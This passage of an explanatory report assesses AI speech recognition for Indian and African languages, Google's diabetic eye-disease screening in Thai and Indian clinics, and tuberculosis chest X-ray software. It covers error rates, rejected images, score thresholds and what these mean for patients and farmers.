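In one of these mistakes, a system turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village). A service that receives this transcript can't tell which crop the farmer is asking about. A more frequent error turned *dava*, a word farmers use for pesticides, into *dabav* (pressure). But the weights can also exaggerate the harm. One of the most common substitutions, with 124 occurrences, was *makai* for *makka*, which both mean maize.

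Chandrashekar M S and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each transcript would still lead to the right advice. They did this for the system with the lowest ordinary error rate in each language.

| Language | Word error rate | Key words wrong, so advice would differ | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 16.2% | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Telugu | 33.2% | 15.1% | 11.9% |
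| Odia | 35.1% | 28.3% | 21.9% |

More than a third of the Hindi transcripts would have led to wrong advice or no advice, although only about one word in six was wrong. Telugu had twice the word error rate but fewer of these bad transcripts. Telugu questions tend to be shorter, which leaves less room for a serious mistake, but GPT-4o, which judged the transcripts, may also be stricter in one language than in another. Nobody compared its judgements with a human expert's, so the table is less reliable as an estimate of how many farmers would get bad advice than as evidence that word error rates predict usefulness poorly.

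The largest improvement in the study came from keeping only the main speaker's words, which required no new training data. Other people often talk in the background when a farmer asks a question, and some systems can separate the voices. Removing the background speech reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's Hindi error rate from 53.5% to 18.5%, because many of its apparent errors were words that other people had said.

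### Small tuned models and large untuned ones

Most large speech recognisers have been trained on very little speech in African languages. OpenAI's Whisper, one of the most widely used free models, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, of which about 5 hours were in Swahili. The simplest remedy is to record more speakers of these languages, and WAXAL is a large attempt to do so.

*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech dataset that Google built with five African organisations, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana. The local partners led the collection and own the recordings. To get natural speech, they asked people to describe pictures in their own language, wherever they were. The dataset contains 2,340 hours of transcribed speech from 5,021 people in 19 languages, and another 11,760 hours not yet transcribed.

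*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used these recordings to compare large models without further training to small ones fine-tuned on each language. Of the large models that covered all 19 languages, the best was a version of Meta's Omnilingual with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which had an average error rate of 52.3%. After fine-tuning, a Meta model with only 300 million parameters reached 36.2%, and a model with 1.6 billion reached 31.5%. The project's website, *African ASR Benchmark* (2026), reports a wider gap, with 38.0% for tuned models and 64.9% for untuned ones, but those figures come from an earlier comparison with only three untuned models. Large models have improved since then, but small tuned ones are still well ahead on average.

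The benefit of fine-tuning varied greatly between languages. It cut the error rate for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, from 85% to 37%. It didn't improve results for Lingala, where an untuned Meta model got 29.5% of words wrong and the best tuned model got 30.1%. Developers should therefore test existing models before paying for new recordings.

Small models also suit places with poor internet connections. The 300-million-parameter model transcribes speech faster than people talk, using one thread of an ordinary processor, so a clinic could run it on its own computer without uploading recordings. On the same hardware, the more accurate 1.6-billion-parameter model takes four to five times the length of the recording and needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory. A single version of this model for all 19 languages was only about 1 point worse on average than 19 separate ones, so a small organisation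 would not have to maintain a model for every language.

Training on other African languages did not make up for missing data in the target language. Olufemi and colleagues left out seven languages, one at a time, and fine-tuned a model on the other 18. Each time, the error rate on the omitted language rose, by between 6 and 47 percentage points. For Malagasy it rose from 28.5% to 75.5%, whereas fine-tuning on Malagasy itself lowered it to 11.7%. The model's original training had included all these languages, and it seems to have lost some of what it had learned about the omitted one. Giving a larger model ten transcribed examples of the omitted language worked better, but it still made 19 more errors per 100 words, on average, than a model fine-tuned on that language. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on 18 languages would need less data to learn a nineteenth, which is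 the more useful question for a language with only a few hours of recordings.

### How many hours a language needs

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for four models fine-tuned on 13 languages, with training data increasing from one hour of speech to as many as 400. The table shows the lowest error rate any of the four achieved.

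| Language | Type of speech | 1 hour | 10 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | read aloud | 22% | 10% | 2% | – |
| Xhosa | read aloud | 28% | 11% | 6% | – |
| Swahili | read aloud | 25% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Luganda | read aloud | 56% | 48% | 30% | 25% |
| Akan | conversation | 46% | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| Ewe | picture descriptions | 48% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Bemba | conversation | 54% | 44% | 38% | 36% |

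Most of the improvement came in the first 50 hours of training data, but the amount needed differs between languages. The error rate for Afrikaans fell to 2% with 50 hours of read speech. Swahili needed 400 hours to reach 11%, and Luganda had fallen to 20% at 200 hours. Akan, Ewe and Bemba were still above 25% at 100 hours and improving slowly. Read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation, which explains part of the difference, but Luganda improved slowly even with read speech. The tests also differ between languages, so Afrikaans may look better partly because its test was easy.

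Starting from a newer model can reduce the amount of data needed. In WaxalNet, Luganda reached 11% with fewer than 50 hours of recordings. But Akan and Ewe ended at 29% there too, with a different and more recent model. Something other than the number of hours seems to be limiting accuracy in these two languages.

Fifty hours of speech is expensive but affordable for a university or a ministry. Kumar and colleagues estimate that one hour of clinical conversation takes five to eight hours to transcribe. At that rate, one person would need 250 to 400 hours to transcribe 50 hours, or six to ten weeks of full-time work, not including checking. Languages with few speakers need about as much work as those with many, so the cost per user is much higher. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, and most of the collections described here relied on universities, foundations or Google.

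### Regional systems and the companies that test them

Speech recognisers can perform poorly on unfamiliar accents even in a language with plenty of data. An earlier benchmark, AfriSpeech-MultiBench, tested English spoken with African accents. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports that recognisers with error rates below 5% on standard English tests do five to ten times worse on African accents. A Nigerian doctor who dictates notes in English could therefore face error rates similar to those a Maithili speaker faces in Bihar.

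*AfriVox-v2* covers unscripted speech from across Africa, including interviews and podcasts. It compares Sahara-v2, a recogniser designed for African speech, with global models in 14 African languages. The table gives word error rates for six of these languages.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Omnilingual (7 billion) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
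| Sesotho | 19.5% | 42.1% | 34.6% |
| Zulu | 25.6% | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| Fulani | 35.2% | 55.7% | 72.9% |
| Luganda | 39.3% | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 23.8% | 32.2% | 32.1% |

All three researchers disclose that they work for Intron Health, the company that makes Sahara-v2. They ran their "best-performing model" on two of the test's three collections, listened to the clips on which it made unusually many errors, and removed those with bad sound or the wrong transcript, about 10% of the total. If the model was Sahara-v2, this procedure removed the faulty clips that lowered Sahara's score and may have left some that lowered only its competitors' scores. Most faulty clips would lower every system's score, though, so the filter probably explains only a small part of Sahara's average lead of 8 points.

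Global models beat the company's product, Sahara-v2, on 5 of the 14 languages, including Luganda and Zulu. A regional specialist is still a good first choice to test, but a Ugandan business that bought Sahara-v2 because of its average score would get worse speech recognition in Luganda than Gemini offers.

Kinyarwanda is the clearest case of a good result in a poor country. Rwanda's income per person is far below India's, yet Sahara-v2 got only 7% of words wrong in Kinyarwanda conversation. According to Nahabwe and colleagues, the language has about 2,000 hours of recordings in Common Voice, a public collection that anyone can add to by reading sentences aloud. Awobade and colleagues warn that some systems may have trained on material similar to the test, which would make them look more accurate on Kinyarwanda and Swahili than they are. Still, three systems from different developers all did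 better on Kinyarwanda than on Zulu, although South Africa is much richer than Rwanda.

Sahara-v2's average error rate was 16% for general speech, 20% for sentences containing a number and 23% for sentences containing a name. The last two rates count every word in those sentences, so they don't measure how often the number or name itself was wrong. A bank that wants to take payments by voice would need to check that separately, much as Digital Green did for crops.

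### What fine-tuning has not fixed

With the most accurate tuned model in WaxalNet, only Luganda (11%) and Malagasy (12%) had error rates below 20%, the usual limit for practical use. Oromo and Shona were just above it at 21%. Soga, Masaaba and Ikposo remained above 40%.

Even the Luganda result applies to a narrow kind of speech. Fine-tuning on picture descriptions made the model better at transcribing them, but when Olufemi and colleagues tested it on Luganda sentences read from a script, it got 51% of the words wrong, up from 44% before fine-tuning. A hospital in Kampala could not assume that the 11% error rate would hold for patients describing symptoms, and would need to test the model on its own recordings.

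Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, was the hardest for every model. Its error rate was still 69% after fine-tuning, although it had 104 hours of transcribed speech, more than twice as much as Luganda. Part of the problem is spelling, because Ikposo uses special letters for vowels that sound similar. Treating these as ordinary letters lowered the error rate by 10 to 13 points, but about six words in ten were still wrong, and nobody has yet explained why.

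Some failures come from the way people train and run a model. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper's largest version on Malagasy, and the resulting model repeated words over and over in about 87% of its transcripts and had an error rate of 106%. The error rate on Amharic was 93%, which they attribute partly to the way Whisper splits the characters of the Ethiopic script into pieces. But Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller version of Whisper on the same collection and had error rates of 19% for Malagasy and 30% for Amharic. Small and large versions of Whisper split characters in essentially the same way, so the splitting can't be the whole explanation. A team that tried only the large version might have wrongly concluded that Malagasy needed more data.

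Some of the remaining errors may be valid transcriptions that differ from the reference text. Two people who independently transcribed the same WAXAL recordings disagreed on 4.8% of characters. One of the tuned models in that study got 12.2% of characters and 42.3% of words wrong. If the ratio of word to character differences is similar for people, two careful transcribers would disagree on about one word in six. The Indian benchmarks accept several spellings, which lowered measured error rates by 6.3 points in one study, but the WAXAL tests accept only one. African error rates in these studies are therefore not directly comparable with Indian ones, and part of the plateau for Akan and Ewe could reflect inconsistent spelling.

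Diack and colleagues tried to measure how well transcripts preserved meaning instead. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score transcripts from a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3n, another Google model. The average score was 0.74 out of 1, although 43% of the words were wrong. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic scored 99 examples, and their scores broadly matched Gemini's. No such check exists for the other 17 languages, and some of their scores look too high. Ikposo transcripts, for example, scored 0.58 even though about four words in five were wrong.

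Olufemi and colleagues consider the error rates too high for uses such as healthcare without further testing. That seems right even if the scores for meaning are accurate, because a transcript that preserves three-quarters of what a patient said can still miss the name of a drug.

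## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists on the Thai photographs it read, but it rejected as unusable more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took in 11 clinics. In some American clinics, about twice that share of photographs have been unusable, so the problem depends on how staff take photographs as well as on a country's wealth.

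### A treatable disease and few specialists

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition is called diabetic retinopathy. The vessels leak or become blocked, and in the most advanced ("proliferative") stage, fragile new ones grow. Leaking fluid can also swell the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision. About 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. Many notice no symptoms until late, so doctors check photographs of the retina to find the disease while laser treatment or injections can still save the patient's sight.

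Regular screening reduces blindness from retinopathy. England screens about 2.2 million people a year, and by 2010 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among its working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades.

Thailand set up a national programme in 2013 that aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues report in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) that it reached fewer than half each year, partly because too few people were trained to read the retinal photographs. The country had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

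*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses took eye photographs and sent them away for assessment before the software arrived. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got a reply within days. Most nurses felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal, but they couldn't judge how serious the disease was.

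### How the system reads a photograph

The software passes a photograph of 779 by 779 pixels through a neural network, which returns several numbers between 0 and 1. These represent its confidence in each level of severity, in the presence of macular swelling and in whether the picture is good enough to grade. The software combines the results of ten such networks and applies thresholds to grade the photograph or reject it. Google trained it on more than 130,000 photographs from an American screening collection and from Indian hospitals.

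Raumviboonsuk and colleagues tested the system on stored photographs from all 13 of Thailand's health regions before trying it in clinics. They compared it with 13 people who graded photographs for the national programme, one in each region. For disease serious enough to refer, the system's sensitivity was 97% and the graders' was 74%. The system's specificity was slightly lower than the graders', at 96% against 98%.

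With the software, a patient's chance of a correct reading would also depend much less on where in Thailand they lived. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% in one region to 95% in another, while the software's ranged from 89% to 99% on the same photographs.

These results exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the grader, the software or both considered them ungradable. When specialists reviewed a sample of the photographs on which the grader and the software disagreed about quality, they agreed with the software 71.5% of the time, so the software wasn't simply too strict.

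### A visit to the clinic

Google tried the system in 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. Over eight months, Beede and colleagues regularly visited to interview the nurses and watch them work. The following example describes a hypothetical patient who runs into all the main problems they recorded, though these didn't all occur at every clinic.

Patients arrive at six in the morning and wait. A nurse photographs the eyes of dozens of people an hour in a room that isn't dark. Light makes the pupil narrow, so less of the camera's flash reaches the retina and parts of the picture come out too dark. The nurse then has to upload the picture to a remote server, where the software runs. A result should take less than ten minutes, but several clinics had poor internet connections. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) quotes one nurse as saying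 that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

Sometimes the software rejected a picture as ungradable even though the nurse saw no sign of disease in it. The nurse then spent more time trying to retake or edit it. Under the study's original rules, patients with ungradable pictures were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist, so they had to go to another clinic on another day. A patient who lived 100 km from the nearest eye specialist and had no car could lose a day's pay to find out that nothing was wrong.

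When the software did give a reading, patients got a result the same morning instead of weeks later, and nurses could immediately refer people with signs of disease. Some nurses also hoped to use the results to support their judgement with doctors who, one nurse told the researchers, "don't believe us."

During the study, Google changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable pictures alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but took up specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

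### Who pays for a rejected photograph

A blurred or dark picture can hide the small bleeds that indicate disease, so software that graded every picture would make more mistakes. On stored Thai images where the system's highest confidence score was below 0.7, its specificity was much lower than the human graders'. Rejecting poor pictures presumably removes many of these uncertain cases, which raises the accuracy the developer can report. It also means that nurses have to retake pictures and some patients have to travel, and neither sensitivity nor specificity measures these burdens.

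Rejecting too few images is also risky. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested a different system at a public health centre in Punjab, in northern India (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). The software rejected only 4 of 686 eyes, while human graders considered 50 ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the software rejected none of the 21. It also found only 27% of the eyes with macular swelling, though poor pictures may not be the main reason. A patient whom the software wrongly cleared would not have to make the journey, but might lose their sight.

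### The trial with 94.7% accuracy

Alongside the interviews, Google and its Thai partners ran a trial at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients. The software detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy and 91.4% sensitivity. The regional specialists who checked the same photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and about the same specificity as the software. Google helped fund the trial, but the result is still good evidence that the software worked in ordinary Thai clinics when it had a usable picture.

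This result is compatible with the high rejection rate because accuracy figures usually leave out rejected images, as the test on stored photographs did, while the rejection rate is a share of all the images nurses took. The trial also left out people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph at all. Retinal Physician reports that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of the trial's images, presumably depending on the clinic.

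The accuracy figure also seems to be based on fewer than 7,651 patients. Its 95% interval, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about three times as wide as it would be with that many patients, so the specialists probably determined the correct answers for only a sample of them.

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have sight-threatening disease. The software rejects the photographs of 21% of people, with or without the disease, and reads the rest with the trial's sensitivity and specificity.

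| | With the disease | Without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came for screening | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Photograph rejected | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Read correctly | 72 | 678 | 750 |
| Read wrongly | 7 | 33 | 40 |

The software is right about 750 of the 790 people whose photographs it reads, or 95%. When the 210 people whose photographs it rejects are included, it gives a correct answer to 75% of the people who come and finds 72 of the 100 who are ill. Referring all 210 to a specialist would raise the number of ill people referred to 93, but it would also send 189 healthy people. If only a third of these 210 people went, 14 of the 21 who are ill would get no diagnosis.

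Referrals also add to the specialists' work. The clinics in the trial referred 31.5% of patients because of retinopathy, macular swelling, poor eyesight or an eye photo that couldn't be graded. At that rate, screening all 4.5 million Thais with diabetes would produce about 1.4 million referrals, or roughly 950 for each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists.

In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening System (DeepEye)*, Kongmalai and Opaswattana (2026) randomly assigned 212 patients at a provincial hospital in Thailand to screening by nurses or by DeepEye, a different system from Google's. DeepEye could not grade 41.9% of its patients, compared with 10.4% for the nurses. DeepEye's accuracy figures cover all 106 people in its group and seem to count most ungradable pictures as referrals.

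On that basis, DeepEye was right for 74% of patients and the nurses for 85%. But the nurses missed 10 of the 24 ill people in their group, while DeepEye missed 1 of 32. Part of DeepEye's high sensitivity may come from referring people whose pictures it couldn't read. It was also slower for patients who didn't need eye drops, at 74 seconds compared with 60, because although the analysis took 15 seconds, staff had to move the files from the camera to the software by hand.

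### Unusable photographs in American clinics

DeepEye's share of ungradable pictures nearly matched one that researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found in 2024. They used screening software in nine primary care settings and two eye clinics. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, 42.5% of photographs from primary care and 14.5% of those from the eye clinics were ungradable.

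The main difference seems to have been who took the photographs. The eye clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer, while medical assistants operated the cameras in primary care. Some of the assistants' pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. The assistants had all been trained on the camera, so Madelyn Class, who led the study, suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. The patients may also have differed, since retinopathy was nearly twice as common in the eye clinics, but that can't explain the badly aimed photographs.

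The quality of the readings varies in rich countries too. Retinal Physician describes a test of seven systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In a test of eight systems on English screening visits, sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 84% to 99%, and each system's results were largely consistent across ethnic groups and levels of deprivation. Buyers in rich countries therefore can't assume that every system on the market works well. Because the two tests used different systems and standards, the difference in their results isn't evidence that American photographs are harder to read.

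### Dark rooms, eye drops and training

Screening staff in England use drops to widen the pupil before photographing the eye. In many poorer countries, field workers with little training take the pictures with handheld cameras at medical camps, and restrictive policies keep them from routinely using drops. According to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022), using a handheld camera without drops has reduced the share of gradable pictures by about 20%. Changing the rules on eye drops might therefore help as much as improving the software.

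Darkening the room is a cheaper remedy. Duggal and colleagues sealed the windows of a room in each of two public health centres and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally. They also gave 15 days of training to the optometrists who took the photographs. Human graders considered 3% of eyes ungradable in the first phase of the study and 7% in the second. The centres served patients with little schooling in villages and small towns, and the centres' photographs were usable far more often than those from primary care in Philadelphia.

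Some systems performed poorly even with good photographs. One of the three that Duggal and colleagues compared reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the human grader found it in 27%. They also dropped a system with US approval from the comparison because it produced too many false alarms.

Developers can also train software on the kind of photograph it will have to assess. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a system trained on photographs that field workers took at 20 sites across India, using handheld cameras and no pupil-dilating drops. Its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 96%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training data, so these figures are weaker evidence than results from new sites would be.

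### Routine use and licensing

The best evidence on Google's system in everyday use comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used it to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), American ophthalmologists regraded a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, but random sampling makes it harder to choose photographs that favor the system.

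On gradable pictures, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It rated four of these cases as moderate, which still led to a referral, so it cleared nobody with severe disease. The accuracy Google had reported in tests therefore held up in routine use, including at rural sites, which supplied 38% of the patients.

The software still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the 947 photographs that the software rejected. The share of patients who left without a result may have been lower than 20.9%, because staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops, and the sample may include failed first attempts.

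The software rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age. Aravind's clinics referred patients with ungradable pictures, so older people would have had to make more unnecessary journeys. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust how strict the filter is. Rejections are easier to manage at a clinic with an ophthalmologist next door than at one a day's travel from a hospital.

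In October 2024 Google licensed the system to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and to Perceptra in Thailand. The companies aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the system had supported more than a million screenings worldwide and could return a result in as little as two minutes.

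Google (2025) announced that Thailand's share of the plan is about 1 million screenings. That is 100,000 a year, enough to screen fewer than 2% of the 6 million people in the country who now have diabetes. Kongmalai and Opaswattana report that only 28% to 31% of people with diabetes in Suphan Buri, the province where they work, had an eye examination each year from 2023 to 2025, about half the national target. In November 2026 the health ministry and the drug company Bayer set a much larger goal of screening 4 million people's retinas with AI, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026).

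### Getting to the specialist

Screening prevents blindness only if people with the disease then get treatment. In Philadelphia, 58% of primary care patients went to their follow-up appointments, compared with 80% of those at the eye clinics. At the health centre in Punjab, Duggal and colleagues confirmed that 9 of 64 referred patients had followed the advice. The true number may be higher, because they reached fewer than half of the patients by telephone. Some of those who did go went to places with no eye service.

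Fast results may help patients get to a specialist. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment as those who didn't, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). One plausible reason is that a nurse can explain the result and arrange the appointment while the patient is still in the room, whereas a letter may arrive weeks later. But a quick result doesn't make the journey easier, and patients in Punjab most often gave the harvest as their reason for not going.

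## Tuberculosis screening software: one score, different cut-offs

Developers of software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis aim it mainly at poorer countries, where the disease is common and radiologists are scarce. The software is useful in most of the places where researchers have tested it. But with the same score threshold, it can find 90% of cases in one group and miss more than a third in another. A screening programme can correct much of this by choosing its own threshold, if it can pay for the sputum tests this requires.

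### From an X-ray to a sputum test

Tuberculosis is curable, but about 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who developed it in 2023 went undiagnosed, according to *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The three products it reviewed were about as accurate as human readers, whose accuracy also varied widely between settings. By June 2025, six products had met WHO's standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

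A neural network analyses the X-ray and gives it a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product, with a higher score meaning stronger signs of tuberculosis. Because an X-ray alone can't confirm the disease, health workers ask people who score above a set threshold to cough up a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria. The usual test, Xpert, uses one cartridge per sample, so a lower threshold uses more cartridges.

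The score is not a probability. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* warns that a score of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk of a score of 0.2, and that a score of 0.5 can mean different things in two products. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) report results from Uganda for qXR, an Indian product, in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. Among the people they tested, only 3% of those with scores between 0.5 and 0.59 had tuberculosis, compared with 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more.

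### Five products in seven countries

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers recruited adults with a cough of at least two weeks at outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. They ran five software products on the X-rays of the same 3,927 people, 23% of whom had tuberculosis. For each product they chose the single threshold that found 90% of cases across all seven countries. WHO's minimum target for this use is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and three of the products met it. The AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

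The table shows where each product's results at that fixed threshold differed from its overall results.

| Product | Made in | Overall specificity | Worse than overall | Better than overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | Netherlands | 73.8% | Sensitivity in Tanzania; specificity in Viet Nam and Madagascar | Sensitivity in South Africa |
| qXR | India | just over 70% | Sensitivity in Uganda; specificity in Viet Nam and Madagascar | – |
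| INSIGHT CXR | South Korea | just over 70% | Sensitivity in Uganda; specificity in South Africa and Madagascar | Specificity in Viet Nam |
| DrAid | Viet Nam | 67.9% | Specificity in Viet Nam and Uganda | Specificity in India |
| Genki | India | 64.8% | Specificity in South Africa and Madagascar | Specificity in Viet Nam |

Products had no obvious advantage in the countries where they were made. DrAid comes from Hanoi but raised more false alarms in Viet Nam than it did overall.

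Across countries, CAD4TB's sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and its specificity from 67% to 83.6%. It met both targets only in South Africa, where its sensitivity was 93.3% and its specificity was 71.6%. Each country had few cases, so chance could explain part of the variation in sensitivity.

Some of the poor results came from the threshold and some from the software's difficulty telling ill and healthy people apart. In Madagascar, CAD4TB found more than 90% of cases but also flagged many people without the disease. Raising the threshold until it found only 90% of cases brought its specificity to at least 76.7%, above its overall result. In Tanzania it needed a lower threshold to find 90% of cases, and its specificity fell to 47.6%. This may be because three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with positive Xpert tests had low levels of bacteria in their sputum. qXR reached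 64% specificity there, so Tanzanian clinics might gain more from changing products than from adjusting CAD4TB.

HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray, and past tuberculosis can leave scars that look like new disease. At 90% sensitivity, the highest specificity of any product was 53% for people with HIV and 58% for people who had already had tuberculosis. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores of people with and without tuberculosis overlap too much in these groups.

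With local thresholds, at least one product met the target in most of the seven countries, and INSIGHT CXR met it in five. The Ugandan site used film X-rays for part of the study, which staff had to scan, but three products still reached about 68% specificity there. CAD4TB returned errors for about 2% of people, far below the share of photographs that Google's eye-screening system rejected.

The software also did better than a blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, which a clinic might use instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* covers 1,392 people in five of the same countries. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB had a specificity of 70.3%, compared with 49.7% for the blood test. The two studies probably share some patients, so the CAD4TB figure is not independent confirmation of the other study's result.

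### Twelve products in a South African survey

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 participants in South Africa's national survey, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The table shows seven of the products.

| Product | Made in | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity there | Sensitivity at 70% specificity |
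|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | South Korea | 0.07 | 67.7% | 89.5% |
| Nexus | South Africa | 0.48 | 67.1% | 88.8% |
| JF CXR-2 | China | 0.23 | 62.7% | 86.4% |
| qXR | India | 0.18 | 62.3% | 86.8% |
| CAD4TB | Netherlands | 3 (out of 100) | 55.7% | 81.0% |
| Genki | India | 0.02 | 54.5% | 84.5% |
| RADIFY | South Africa | 0.02 (reached only 83%) | 32.5% | 43.4% |

South African companies made both the least accurate product and one of the two best, Nexus, though Nexus uses a model from Google Research. Some manufacturers recommend the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, as a threshold. At that threshold, Nexus would have found 89% of cases, but ChestEye and XrayAME would each have found fewer than half.

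An earlier study in Bangladesh of the same version of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity with a threshold of 50. In the South African survey, that threshold would have found only 64% of cases, and Qin and colleagues had to lower it to 3 to find 90%.

The difference probably has more to do with who was screened than with the country. The Bangladeshi patients had symptoms, while 57% of the South Africans with tuberculosis reported none, and X-rays tend to show less in early disease. Among coughing outpatients in South Africa, who were part of the seven-country comparison, CAD4TB found 93% of cases with a threshold of about 36. In the survey, it found only 81% even with a threshold of 12. A single national threshold would therefore work badly in either South Africa's clinics or its community surveys.

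The true sensitivity in the community may be even lower. The survey didn't test the sputum of people who had no symptoms and a normal X-ray, so any cases among them are missing from the figures.

### When tuberculosis is rare

The rarer tuberculosis is, the more sputum tests it takes to find one case. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people with software that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 200 of them (2%) have tuberculosis, the software flags 90% of those, or 180, and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 30% of the other 9,800 people, or 2,940. The table compares this programme with one in a district where 0.2% have the disease, assuming that the sputum test is always right and costs $13, the price in WHO's guidance.

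| | 2% have tuberculosis | 0.2% have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Cases found | 180 | 18 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 2,940 | 2,994 |
| Sputum tests needed | 3,120 | 3,012 |
| Tests per case found | 17 | 167 |
| Cost of tests per case found | $225 | $2,175 |

The two districts need almost the same number of tests, but testing finds a tenth as many cases in the second. A clinic with only 500 cartridges that tested people in the order they arrived would run out after screening about 1,600 people. By then it would have found about 29 cases in the first district or 3 in the second.

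According to WHO, fewer than 5% of people screened in the community typically have tuberculosis, compared with 10% to 20% of patients who come to a health facility with signs of it. At 20% prevalence, the same software would find one case for every 2.3 tests. Tuberculosis is generally rarer in richer places, so false alarms tend to be a worse problem there, the reverse of the pattern in most of the earlier examples.

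The clinic with 500 cartridges would do better to raise its threshold and test only people with high scores. Qin and colleagues modelled a programme that could test one person in ten, where 2% had tuberculosis. Lunit's product would still find 75% of cases, or about 150 people from 1,000 tests. Finding another 30 would take more than 2,000 further tests. Without those tests, the 30 people would still be ill and might infect others.

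Community screening may produce fewer false alarms than this example. Sung and colleagues estimated a specificity of 83.6% at about 90% sensitivity among everyone they screened in Uganda, most of whom had clear X-rays. That specificity would reduce the false alarms in the first district from 2,940 to about 1,600. But they did not ask for sputum from the 83% of people who scored below 0.1. Their estimate assumes that one in 1,000 of these people had tuberculosis. If three in 1,000 did, the software's sensitivity would be about 75%.

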